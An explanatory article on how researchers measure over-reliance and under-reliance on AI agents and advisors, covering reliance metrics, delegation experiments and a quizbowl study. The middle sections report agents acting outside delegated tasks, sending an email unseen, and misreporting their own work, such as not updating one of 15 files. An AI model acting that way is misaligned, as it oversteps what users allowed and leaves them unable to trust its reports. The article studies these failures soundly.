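# Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance on AI agents

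## What does it mean to rely on an AI agent too much or too little?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps, whereas an ordinary chatbot only gives an answer. A coding agent, for instance, opens a program's files, edits them and runs the tests. The user decides what to hand over, how much of the work to check, and whether to keep the result. Over-reliance means accepting wrong output, or handing over or leaving unchecked something that needed a person's attention, and it lets faults through. Under-reliance means rejecting correct output, or doing or checking by hand what the agent could safely have done alone. This wastes time, and it is easier to overlook than over-reliance because it causes no visible failure.

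Psychologists and engineers studied how people rely too much or too little on autopilots and factory controllers decades before anyone built this kind of AI agent, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

### One repair, five terms

Suppose a shop's website charges the wrong total when a customer returns part of an order, and the site's developer asks a coding agent to fix the bug.

Her *trust* is her willingness to risk a loss because she expects the agent to do well. It is an attitude she has or lacks before she types anything. *Delegation* happens when she sends the request, before there is a repair to judge. The agent then finds the faulty function, rewrites it, runs the tests and reports that the totals are now correct. *Checking* is the effort she spends finding out whether that is true. She might read the changed lines, or place a test order and return half of it. Some papers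 call this verification or monitoring. *Adoption* happens when she accepts the change and puts it on the live site. *Reliance* covers both delegating the task and acting on the result.

Delegating a task to an AI agent hands over decisions as well as work. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) gives "fix a piece of code" as an example of an instruction that leaves open how the work should be done. The agent therefore also decides which files to change and what to report back. A person may want help without handing over those decisions. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), on how people choose among AI advisors, distinguishes choosing an advisor to consult from authorising it to act. The developer could ask the agent what is wrong with the refund code and still write the fix herself.

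### Right or wrong, accepted or rejected

Once somebody knows whether the output was right, a two-by-two table sorts every decision to keep it or throw it out.

| | The person accepts it | The person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **The output is right** | Appropriate reliance (correct adherence) | Under-reliance (detrimental override) |
| **The output is wrong** | Over-reliance (detrimental adherence) | Appropriate reliance (corrective override) |

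The names in brackets come from Schoeffer and colleagues. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) applies them to an experiment in which people received AI advice that was right on 75% of trials. The share of decisions in the two appropriate cells was 61.8% with plain advice and 66.9% with the most detailed version. The groups differed in how often they followed the AI, not in how well they told good advice from bad, so it would be a mistake to read the higher share as better judgement. Someone who accepted every recommendation without reading it would have scored 75%. Researchers build scoring formulas on these cells partly to deal with this problem.

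The table also fits adoption better than it fits other parts of working with an agent, such as delegating tasks and checking results. A developer who never delegates the repair has no output to put in any cell, even if the agent would have finished in a minute. A developer who spends an afternoon checking a correct one-line change before accepting it is counted in the same cell as one who gave it a brief, appropriate check. Both are under-reliance in the ordinary sense, but a count of accepted and rejected outputs misses them.

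### Misuse, disuse and the place of trust

The standard names for the two mistakes come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). *Misuse* is over-reliance on automation, which leads operators to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. *Disuse* is the neglect of automation that would have helped, which they traced largely to false alarms. When designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the dangerous condition is, most of its alerts are false, and operators start to ignore it. Their third term, *abuse*, describes designers and managers automating a function without regard for the effect on the people who have to supervise it.

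*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) examines the part trust plays in relying on automation too much or too little. In one of its examples, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In another, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose, whereas reliance is a behaviour. People's beliefs about a system shape their trust in it, and that trust shapes their intention to rely on it. They can act on the intention only as far as circumstances allow, so operators may trust a machine but not use it because they have no time to switch it on.

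How much people rely on an AI agent doesn't always match how much they trust it. A developer with a release due in ten minutes may deploy a fix to the live site even though she distrusts the agent that wrote it. She may trust the same agent a lot and still test the refund code by hand, because an error there would cost customers money. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) heard accounts of both kinds when they interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI for *Looks Fine to Me*. One said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless." Another would not use an output directly when the task was high-priority, but accepted low-stakes output more readily. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, similarly reports that how closely people watched an agent depended on their trust in it, but also on how risky the task felt, how much time they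 had and how tired they were.

A trust questionnaire and a record of what people did therefore measure different things, and neither can replace the other. For example, a user who accepts every change may be confident in the agent or may have given up reading the changes.

Lee and See also described three aspects of appropriate trust. *Calibration* is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability, and distrust falls short of it. *Resolution* is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. With poor resolution, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. *Specificity* is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. A developer who trusts a coding agent equally to correct spelling and to change the payment database has trust of low specificity. That trust could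 be about right on average but wrong in both cases. Calibration can also describe behaviour, as the match between how much a person relies on an agent and how reliable the agent is in the case at hand.

A related term, *automation bias*, refers to the tendency to favour automated suggestions and disregard evidence against them. It leads to two kinds of error. The developer commits an error of commission if she accepts the repair even though her own test order shows a wrong total. She commits an error of omission if she misses a second broken page because the agent didn't warn her about it. People seem to have little insight into their own bias. In one experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine shut it down, yet the same pilots insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced the power. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents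 Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the EU AI Act calls for human overseers to stay alert to automation bias. People can also over-rely on an agent without this bias, as when a rushed developer suspects that the code is bad but ships it anyway.

Researchers still do not agree on what "appropriate reliance" means. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found 22 empirical papers that measured appropriate reliance on AI advice with objective metrics, and grouped them by three views of what the term means. Twenty of the 22 papers studied novices.

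### From a piece of advice to a piece of work

Most of those experiments share a set-up that psychologists first used to study advice between people. An advisor gives an answer, and a judge accepts it or decides otherwise. Researchers can then measure reliance by counting how often the judge accepts the advice. This measure has a known weakness even when the advisor is human, because a judge who agrees with the advisor may already have held the same opinion.

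The set-up fits language models poorly. A conversation has no single moment of decision, since the user asks, refines and asks again, and an early suggestion may influence everything that follows. Users can also accept only part of a response, such as one paragraph but not the next, or an argument but not its conclusion. And people ask the same model about facts and about their relationships, but relationship questions have no agreed standard for a right answer.

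Researchers can measure how much of a draft users keep after editing, track reliance from turn to turn, or record whether people open the sources behind an answer. They can also judge reliance by whether the user reaches their goal, rather than by the model's output. Over-reliance then means relying on the model and missing the goal, and under-reliance means missing a goal that the model would have reached. This last approach works for open-ended tasks, but it counts sensible reliance as over-reliance when the user misses the goal through bad luck.

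Agents strain the old set-up further, first because they produce so much material. Mitchell and colleagues trace how the overseer's job has grown from checking a classifier's single prediction or risk score, to checking a chatbot's long text or block of code, to checking an agent's stream of plans, tool calls and intermediate results. This stream arrives faster than anyone can properly review it, and an error in an early step can carry through all the later ones.

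An agent can also do harm before anyone reads its output, for example by deleting a file or spending money, whereas bad advice does no harm until somebody follows it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) says this is why agents worsen the old problem of misuse and disuse. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students who used a general-purpose agent, almost all were dissatisfied with one task, in which the agent sent an email without showing it to them first. Once they had delegated the task, the students had no chance to accept or reject the email, so the table's "accept" and "reject" columns don't apply.

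An agent can also deliver the right result by the wrong means. Mittal and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts for complaints about how agents had carried out delegated work and found 6,623. The agent had acted outside the task in 7.5% of them and misreported its own actions in 10.3%. In one case of misreporting, the user found out only later that the agent had not updated one of 15 files. The complaints show that such failures occur but, as the researchers stress, are weak evidence of how often. Still, whoever fills in the table for an agent has to decide whether "right" means only that the refund total is correct or also that the agent left the rest of the site alone.

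People tend to notice errors of this sort late. When Mittal and colleagues showed descriptions of the failures to 73 experienced users, the failures rated as most severe were also the ones users thought hardest to notice. These ratings are opinions, from 14 to 17 people per type of failure. Dissanayake and colleagues measured behaviour by having 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes left a defect the supplied checks did not catch. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. The sample was small and mostly of intermediate skill, but the confidence ratings are hard to dismiss.

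Finally, the user of an agent chooses when to check its work. She can follow every step, approve only the risky ones, read the result at the end, or never read it. An agent is useful largely because she doesn't have to watch it all the time, so leaving it unchecked is not in itself a mistake. The right amount of checking depends on how much effort it takes and how much harm an error would do.

### Judging the result and judging the policy

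This leaves two ways to judge whether a decision was over-reliance: by whether the output was wrong (the outcome standard), or by whether leaving it unchecked was sensible given what the user knew at the time (the policy standard).

The outcome and policy standards can disagree in either direction. Suppose the agent has reworded 200 error messages correctly, so the developer accepts the next one unread, and it contains a mistake. By the outcome standard she over-relied, but her policy was fine because the agent had a good record, the harm was small, and the time needed to read every message would have outweighed the harm from a rare error. Now suppose she puts the refund repair on the live site unread, from an agent she has never used before, and the repair happens to be correct. This is appropriate reliance by the outcome standard, but over-reliance by the policy standard, because she risked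 customers' money without any experience of the agent to justify it.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes outcome-graded from strategy-graded reliance on AI advice and argues for the strategy-graded definition, under which reliance is appropriate when a person defers to an AI that can be expected to do better than the person would. The paper objects to grading by outcome because nobody can know whether reliance was appropriate until the result is in, and because identical cases can get different grades. If two loan applicants have the same data and the same AI recommendation, but one repays and the other defaults, the outcome standard grades trusting the AI as appropriate in only one of the two cases. In another example, a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. An uncertain person should defer to this AI, but the outcome standard counts deferring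 as a mistake on the rare occasions when the AI is wrong.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) adds that grading decisions only as right or wrong leaves out the size of the misjudgement. Siding with the AI is a small mistake when it and the person were about equally likely to be right and a serious one when the person was much more likely to be right, but both count as one case of over-reliance.

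The policy standard looks better to me on paper than in use, 

because somebody has to decide which information the user should have used. *In Search of Verifiability* lists several candidates. One is the AI's track record alone. Another is the features of the case: photographers leave a camera on automatic exposure most of the time and override it in snow, where they know it errs. A third is the kind of answer, since a person who knows that an AI almost never gives false positives can accept its positive answers and look hard only at the negative ones. Each addition makes the standard stricter. An experimenter can fix these probabilities in advance, but someone who studies agents in ordinary use mostly has to guess them.

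Good reliance also doesn't guarantee good work. The same paper describes two hypothetical people, Avery and Blake, who each sort images into 1,000 classes with an AI that is right only 10% of the time but explains its answers well enough that they can tell when it is right. They accept those answers and classify the other 90% of the images themselves, so both rely on the AI almost perfectly when reliance is graded by outcome. Avery is right 80% of the time alone and reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% with the AI. Blake is right 50% of the time alone and reaches 55% with it.

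In many cases the two standards agree. Dissanayake and colleagues told participants beforehand that the supplied checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee that every requirement was met. A participant who submitted defective code because it passed those checks over-relied by the outcome standard. Given the warning, the participant arguably over-relied by the policy standard too, although that standard recommends checking less when little is at stake, as in a laboratory exercise.

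## How is reliance scored when the right answer is known?

Most experiments on reliance use questions with known answers and have people answer each one alone, see the AI's answer, and then give a final answer. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collect a first answer before showing the advice.

A person's first answer shows whether they already agreed with the AI, which a simple count of accepted advice cannot show. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, add an ethical reason for recording it, because bad advice that turns someone away from a right answer is ethically different from bad advice to someone who would have been wrong anyway. They score only cases where the first answer and the advice differ.

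### Two hundred decisions

Suppose the shop's developer gets advice from an AI while sorting 200 bug reports into real faults and false alarms. An experimenter already knows which are which. The numbers are invented.

| Her first answer | The AI's answer | Reports | What she does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 60 | Switches in 42, keeps her answer in 18 |
| Right | Wrong | 40 | Keeps her answer in 30, switches in 10 |
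| Right | Right | 90 | Keeps her answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Keeps her answer |

She gets 130 reports right on her own (65%). The AI gets 150 right (75%), and her final answers are right for 162 (81%). The table gives the counts needed to calculate the usual measures.

| Measure | Formula | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Switches to right advice ÷ cases where she was first wrong and the AI right | 42/60 = 0.70 |
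| Under-reliance rate | Right advice refused ÷ the same cases (1 − RAIR) | 18/60 = 0.30 |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Right first answers kept ÷ cases where she was first right and the AI wrong | 30/40 = 0.75 |
| Over-reliance rate | Switches to wrong advice ÷ the same cases (1 − RSR) | 10/40 = 0.25 |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ all first disagreements | 52/100 = 0.52 |
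| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the AI's ÷ all decisions | 152/200 = 0.76 |

RAIR and RSR come from Schemmer and colleagues, and a perfect score on each is 1. Experiments such as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) still use both. The last two formulas, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) presents alongside RAIR and RSR, do not depend on who was right. If the developer had switched in 22 of the 60 cases where the AI was right and in 30 of the 40 where it was wrong, her switch fraction would still be 0.52. But she would have finished with 122 right answers, fewer than she gets without the AI.

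When the answer is a number, a person can move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers then use the weight on advice, also called weight of advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If the developer first guesses that a repair will take 40 minutes, the AI says 60, and she settles on 55, the weight is 15/20 = 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it fully. The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate. The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review inverts the fraction, which would give lower scores to people who moved further. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that, among the common measures of how far people follow advice, only this one extends to answers on a continuous scale. Like the switch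 fraction, the weight shows how far someone followed the advice but not whether she should have.

### The same ten mistakes, four rates

The developer switched to a wrong answer ten times, which is 25% of the 40 cases in which she was right and the AI was wrong, 10% of the 100 disagreements, and 5% of all 200 decisions. If "over-reliance" means ending up with the AI's wrong answer for any reason, the ten reports on which both were wrong from the start also count, and the rate becomes 20 out of the AI's 50 wrong answers, or 40%.

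Researchers use different denominators. In the appendix to their review, Raees and Papangelis divide by all disagreements, which gives 10%. Ten of the 22 studies take what they call the traditional view, which ignores the first answer and would count the shared errors as over-reliance. Another ten take the appropriateness view, which is built on RAIR and RSR and leaves those errors out. The other two take a dominance view, which sorts all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer by whether the outcome was beneficial or detrimental.

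A paper that reports 5% over-reliance may therefore describe the same behaviour as one that reports 25%. To compare the two, readers need each paper's denominator or, better, its raw counts.

The same formula can miss some over-reliance when there are more than two possible answers. The developer had only two, so whenever she and the AI disagreed, one of them was right. With four possible diagnoses, a doctor and an AI can disagree and both be wrong. A doctor who then switches to the AI's diagnosis has relied on bad advice, but RSR leaves the case out because the doctor's first diagnosis was also wrong.

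### Reluctance can pass for judgement

RAIR and RSR also need to be read together. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Their AI was right on 86% of reviews overall, but they chose each person's 16 reviews so that it was right on exactly half. One group saw only the AI's verdict, while the other also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it.

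The verdict-only group had a RAIR of 29.6% and an RSR of 71.9%, which means they followed 29.6% of the right advice they needed and 28.1% of the wrong advice they could have resisted. Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but I doubt it, because someone who switched at random three times in ten would get nearly the same scores, with a RAIR of 30% and an RSR of 70%. The developer, by contrast, followed 70% of the right advice and 25% of the wrong advice.

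The highlighting seems to have helped a little. RAIR rose to 38.9% and RSR barely changed, at 69.5%, so people now followed good advice somewhat more often than bad. But the rise in RAIR was only just statistically significant (p = 0.05), and each person's RAIR was based on about four decisions, because the AI was right on eight of the reviews and people alone were wrong on a little under half.

Schemmer and colleagues describe the low RAIR as severe under-reliance. It was under the outcome standard, since people rejected a lot of correct advice, but their behavior is harder to fault under the policy standard. On these 16 reviews, the AI did no better than chance, while people working alone were right about 55% of the time. Nobody had told participants how accurate the AI was, but someone who knew would have had no reason to follow its advice without some further clue that it was right.

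### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

People can perform worse than they could with an AI because they follow it too often or too seldom overall, or because they follow it at about the right rate but in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, by Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman, separates these two kinds of loss. A contradiction in published results motivated the work. When a person with an AI does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, the person apparently should have followed the AI more. Yet most of the mistakes researchers counted in such experiments came from people accepting wrong advice, which suggests they should have followed it less.

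The framework starts from the *reliance level*, the share of disagreements in which the person ends up with the AI's answer. For the developer it is 52%, the same as her switch fraction. The appropriate level is that of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers and knows how likely each is to be right. A person over-relies if her level is above the appropriate one and under-relies if it is below. By this definition a person can't do both, even if she makes individual mistakes in both directions.

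Guo and colleagues then compare four scores, with a point here for each right answer:

- The baseline is the better of always following the AI and always following the person. Here it is the AI's 150.
- The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score. With perfect hindsight she would follow the AI in exactly the 60 disagreements where it is right and reach 190, missing only the ten reports that both got wrong.
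- The "mis-reliant" benchmark is the best score possible at the person's own reliance level. An ideal decision-maker restricted to following the AI in 52 disagreements would choose 52 of those 60 and reach 182.
- The person's actual score is 162.

The benchmark is 40 points above the baseline, and this gap is the unit for measuring losses:

reliance loss = (190 − 182) ÷ 40 = 20%

discrimination loss = (182 − 162) ÷ 40 = 50%

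The developer loses 8 right answers by following the AI slightly too rarely, and 20 by choosing the wrong disagreements in which to follow it. Encouraging her to trust the AI more would reduce the smaller loss. If she had switched in 60 disagreements picked at random, her reliance level would have been ideal and her reliance loss zero, but she would have ended with 142 right answers on average, fewer than the AI gets alone. Signal detection theory in psychology similarly separates how readily people raise an alarm from how well they can tell a fault from a normal case.

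The benchmark assumes hindsight, which a real decision-maker doesn't have. Two bug reports can look alike although only one describes a real fault, so some of those 20 lost answers may have been impossible for anyone to get right. Researchers would like to estimate how often the AI is right in each kind of case, but this is hard when the cases are texts, because nearly every one is unique. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper bound on the benchmark, which assumes hindsight, and a lower bound, which groups similar cases and estimates the odds within each group. They used the upper bound to reanalyse three earlier experiments and report that the experiments' conclusions also held under the lower bound.

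In one of those experiments, Bansal and colleagues had people answer multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI about as accurate as they were. Explaining the AI's answers did not improve results, and the researchers suspected that the explanations caused over-reliance. The reanalysis confirms that people followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, but this hurt their results very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. If so, a warning to trust the AI less would have helped little, and people needed help spotting which answers were likely to be wrong.

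In Lai and Tan's experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so consistently better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by consulting them. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether people can add something to the AI's judgement. Participants who were told the AI's overall accuracy also had a smaller discrimination loss than those who saw a heatmap explanation. This is odd, because the accuracy figure is the same for every review and can't show which advice is wrong. Perhaps knowing it helped participants weigh their own doubts. Guo and colleagues concede that in practice a remedy for one kind of loss will probably affect the other.

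The third reanalysis covers an experiment in which Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction along with the question, while others made their own prediction first, as in the standard design. Those who answered first had lower reliance loss but slightly higher discrimination loss. Asking for a first answer thus seems to change the behaviour it is meant to measure. This matters for AI agents because a developer who asks an agent for a repair has usually not written one first. Experiments that make people answer first may show a better overall level of reliance than the same people would have at work.

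The framework also assumes a choice between two complete answers, so it doesn't cover cases where a developer keeps half of an agent's change and rewrites the rest. It also doesn't show why someone is bad at judging when to rely on the AI. They may misjudge how likely the AI is to be right, or how likely they are to be right themselves.

Later work tries to identify the information that people fail to use. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) estimates how much an ideal decision-maker who already knows the person's decision would gain from each available piece of information. A large gain means the person has not made full use of that information. If the same information would add little to the AI's prediction, the AI has probably used it already, and an explanation could point the person to it. The method covers only information that the researchers recorded.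 *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) also looks for information that is reflected in the person's decisions but not the AI's, and the reverse. *ComplLLM* (2026) trains language models to point out unused information in written material.

### What studies report

In Raees and Papangelis's review, the most common objective measure was accuracy of the final answer, used in 16 of the 22 studies. Thirteen studies reported over-reliance, 10 reported RAIR, 9 reported RSR and 8 reported under-reliance. Eight used agreement fraction, and 7 or 8 used switch fraction (the review's text and table differ by one). Only one used weight on advice.

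These counts probably make the field's measurement practices look better than they are. The review left out studies that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching, so it can't show how common such studies are. Even among the included studies, over-reliance got more attention than under-reliance. Most of the studies used fixed answer categories and had participants handle each case once, so the measures have had little testing on open-ended output or on reliance that changes over weeks of use.

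### Asking people how much they trust it

Twenty of the 22 studies also asked participants for ratings, most often of confidence in their own decisions and sometimes of trust in the AI. These questions are easy to ask, and researchers can use them even when nobody knows the right answer. How well the ratings match behaviour depends a good deal on when researchers ask for them.

Schemmer and colleagues measured trust once, at the end, by asking participants to rate four statements, such as "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy", on a seven-point scale. Average trust was 4.45 in the group that saw only the verdict and 4.40 in the group that also saw the highlighting, so the questionnaire did not reflect the nine-percentage-point difference in RAIR between the groups.

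*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) measured trust after every problem. Each participant worked through 30 problems, answering alone, seeing the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and answering again. Participants then learned the right answer and rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help with the task. The researchers tested whether this rating was correlated with switching answers on the *next* problem, counting only problems where the person and the AI first disagreed. Two groups of 30 people answered two-option school science questions, and 20 doctors chose among four diagnoses for simulated patients. The AI was also simulated, which let the researchers control how often it was right. It was right 71% of the time for the doctors and one science group, and 64% of the time for the other science group, where it also overstated its confidence.

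Trust correlated positively with switching in all three groups (0.80 to 0.95). It also correlated positively with over-reliance (0.50 to 0.78) and negatively with under-reliance (−0.74 to −0.90). Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

The correlations make the evidence look stronger than it is. Srinivasan and Thomason pooled the decisions made at each trust score and correlated the scores with the average behaviour at each one. Averaging removes most of the variation between people and between problems, so a correlation of 0.9 here doesn't mean that a person's trust score predicts what she will do next. Pooling also obscures whether more trusting people switch more in general or the same person switches more after her trust has risen.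 The doctors' figures also rest on few cases, since twenty doctors could supply at most 580 usable decisions, and the AI was wrong in only about 170 of those.

The pattern fits a change in how often people follow advice overall. As trust rises, people accept more advice, both good and bad, so over-reliance rises and under-reliance falls. In Guo and colleagues' terms, trust seems to change the reliance level, but these correlations don't show that it helps people tell good advice from bad.

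Trust ratings can still be useful while people work. In further experiments, Srinivasan and Thomason randomly assigned some participants to see an explanation supporting the AI's answer only when their last trust rating was 4 or lower. At those moments, under-reliance was 13% to 31% lower than among people who never saw explanations, and final answers were more accurate. Showing the explanation every time did not bring similar gains, and it made the doctors less accurate. Showing reasons *against* the AI's answer only when trust was high reduced over-reliance at those moments by 10% to 23%.

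The researchers also tried to infer trust from the record of the interaction instead of using the ratings. None of their methods reliably identified the moments of low and high trust, so the ratings carry information that was hard to recover from behaviour.

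## Is handing over a task measured differently from accepting an answer?

When someone delegates a task, there is no output yet to call right or wrong. Suppose the developer hands ten repairs to a coding agent and eight come back correct. If she would have got nine right in the same time, she lost by delegating, and if she would have got only five right, she gained. The score for a delegation is therefore a difference:

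gain from delegating = result with the agent − result without it

The result of handing over a task has to include the user's time. Mittal and colleagues paraphrase a Reddit user who "babysat" most of an agent's actions and found that the job took several times longer than doing it alone. Delegating that job was a mistake even if the work came out right.

Either the person or the AI does the task, so researchers see only one result and have to estimate the other, which they call the counterfactual. In experiments on advice, the person's first answer shows how they would have done without the AI, but someone who delegates doesn't write one, because they are delegating to avoid that work. The person deciding whether to delegate faces the same difficulty. *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), a behavioural study of passing single cases to an AI, notes that people have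 to assess both their own ability and the AI's.

### Answer it yourself, or let the AI answer

The simplest experiments fix the AI's accuracy in advance. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work through three tasks of ten questions each. Before each question, participants chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer. Biswas and colleagues scripted the AI to be right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel-planning questions and 90% of questions about pictures.

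For the grammar questions, people only had to judge whether a sentence was correct, so random guessing would have been right half the time. Nobody should have kept delegating these questions after learning how bad the AI was at them. Nearly everyone should have delegated the picture questions. For travel planning, the right choice depended on the person's own skill, and there is no record of how people who delegated would have answered on their own.

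After each question, participants saw the right answer and estimated how likely the AI was to get the next one right. Biswas and colleagues found that these estimates predicted delegation better than participants' self-confidence did. But participants revised their estimates only about half as much as Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence) prescribes. The estimates also carried over between tasks. A person whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher, although the AI's record on grammar did not predict its accuracy on pictures. Lee and See called this low specificity, and it means that people may delegate too much in one task because the AI did well in another.

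### A quiz with a mute button

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) measured delegation and adoption in the same people. They ran two tournaments of quizbowl, an academic trivia game, with 23 experienced players in nine teams. For each match, a team picked two AI teammates. Entrants in an open competition had built the 16 agents, whose accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%. The agents played under nicknames, so teams had to learn what each one could do by playing with it. The agents only had to answer questions, which makes them much simpler than a coding agent. The 24 matches yielded 387 delegation decisions and 1,440 adoption decisions.

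Each match has 20 rounds, and each round opens with a "tossup", a question whose clues get steadily easier. A moderator reads it aloud, and any player, human or AI, can buzz in to answer. A right answer earns 10 points. A wrong answer before the question ends loses 5 points and bars the whole team from that question. The team that gets the tossup right then answers a three-part bonus question worth up to 30 points.

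An AI agent buzzes without consulting its teammates, who can control it only by muting it at the start of a match or between rounds. Once muted, it can't buzz for the rest of the match. If they leave it on, they delegate the next tossup to it before anyone knows what it will answer. One agent buzzed with "Willy Wonka", at 90% confidence, on a question whose answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it. A muted agent still offers answers in the bonus, so a team can refuse to let an agent act and still use its advice.

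Each of the 387 delegation decisions is a tossup response, recorded with whether the AIs were muted. Teams muted an agent only about 150 times.

### Scoring a muting

For each chance to mute, the researchers estimated how many tossup points the team would have scored if it had chosen differently. They also worked out the oracle, the best possible muting strategy for someone who knew every question and buzz in advance.

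Suppose that in one match an agent, if left on, would buzz correctly on question 2 and wrongly on questions 5, 9, 13 and 17. Leaving it on throughout yields 10 − 20 = −10 points. The oracle mutes it after question 2 and keeps the 10 points, so the largest possible gain from muting is 20. A team that mutes it after question 9 ends on 0 and gets half of that gain. A team that mutes it before the first question gets the same score, although the first team trusted the agent for too long and the second not long enough.

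In the tournaments, eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their agents than they would have by leaving them on, and they achieved 79% of the oracle's gain. The ninth team was strong on its own, muted too aggressively and lost points that its agents would have won.

The timing looks worse, with only 9% of mutings at the best moment, 73% too late and 18% too early. The early ones missed by more, 9.8 questions on average. Gor and colleagues conclude that over-reliance was more frequent than under-reliance but less severe. They also report that the average muting came 3.4 questions too early, which doesn't fit the other figures. The early mutings alone would make the average less than two questions early (18% of 9.8), and the late ones would make it later.

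Muting an agent late also isn't much evidence of bad judgement. A team that knows nothing about an agent has to see it make some mistakes before having a reason to mute it, but the oracle is given those mistakes beforehand. Scoring a sensible team against the oracle therefore counts the time it spends learning as over-reliance. Capturing 79% of the gain is impressive by this standard.

The counterfactual is also incomplete. The points are easy to work out when a muted agent would have buzzed early and been right. But when an agent buzzed early and was wrong, its team was barred from the question, so nobody knows whether a human teammate would have answered it. The researchers also left out the bonus questions a team earns by winning a tossup. These are worth up to three times as much as the tossup, so the scores understate how much both good and bad buzzes mattered.

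Teams also showed which agents they trusted by the order in which they picked them. In the in-person tournament, agents that teams picked earlier tended to win more points (a rank correlation of 0.76 across eight agents). The correlation online was 0.57, which isn't statistically significant with so few agents.

### Accepting answers in the same game

The bonus round measures adoption in two stages. The human players first agree on an answer without help. This answer doesn't count towards their score, and nobody tells them whether it is right. They then see an answer from each AI, with a confidence score and an explanation, and give a final answer that does count.

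In 998 decisions, the team's first answer was wrong and the right one appeared in at least one AI's output, even if only in the explanation. The team kept its wrong answer in about 39 of these, an under-reliance rate of 3.9%. In the 666 decisions where the team's first answer was right, the over-reliance rate was 1.7%, or about 11 cases.

Neither rate is directly comparable with the rates in studies that use RAIR and RSR. The 666 decisions include hundreds in which an AI agreed with the team's right answer, so the team had little reason to abandon it. Teams abandoned their right answer in eight (12.9%) of the 62 decisions where neither AI agreed with it, which is closer to what other studies call over-reliance. The under-reliance rate is low partly because teams were unsure of their first answer, or had none, in 820 of the 998 decisions. They missed the AI's help in 1.1% of those decisions,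 compared with 16.9% of the decisions where they were confident.

The rates are approximate. The two denominators add up to 1,664, but there were only 1,440 decisions, and no decision can belong to both groups. Gor and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, and they give slightly lower rates, 3.7% and 1.5%, in the abstract of the conference version.

By these figures, the teams more often relied on the AIs too little than too much when accepting answers, but they more often muted the AIs too late than too early. A researcher who had recorded only one of these decisions could have judged the same players too distrustful or too trusting, depending on which one.

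The usual formulas have no category for some of the successes. In 5.5% of cases, the team's final answer was right although neither the team nor either AI had given the right answer at first. The paper doesn't make clear what this is a percentage of, but it fits the other figures only as a share of all 1,440 decisions, which makes about 79. In some of these, the team may have found the right answer in an AI's explanation, even though that AI had settled on a wrong one. In others, the discussion may have helped someone remember the answer.

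### When an AI confirms a wrong answer

In 31 decisions, the team's first answer was wrong, one AI gave the same wrong answer, and the other gave the right one. The team failed to switch in 20 of them (64.5%, though the conference abstract gives 60.7%). Those 20 cases made up about half of all the under-reliance in the tournament. When neither AI gave the team's wrong answer, the team failed to switch 2.0% of the time. Confident teams were especially likely to keep an answer that an AI had also given, doing so in 81% of 21 cases.

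Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. An AI's agreement probably makes people more confident, but the tournament can't show that it caused the errors, because the researchers didn't control when an AI agreed. Some questions have a tempting wrong answer that both people and language models are likely to give, and a team might have stuck to such an answer even if no AI had agreed with it.

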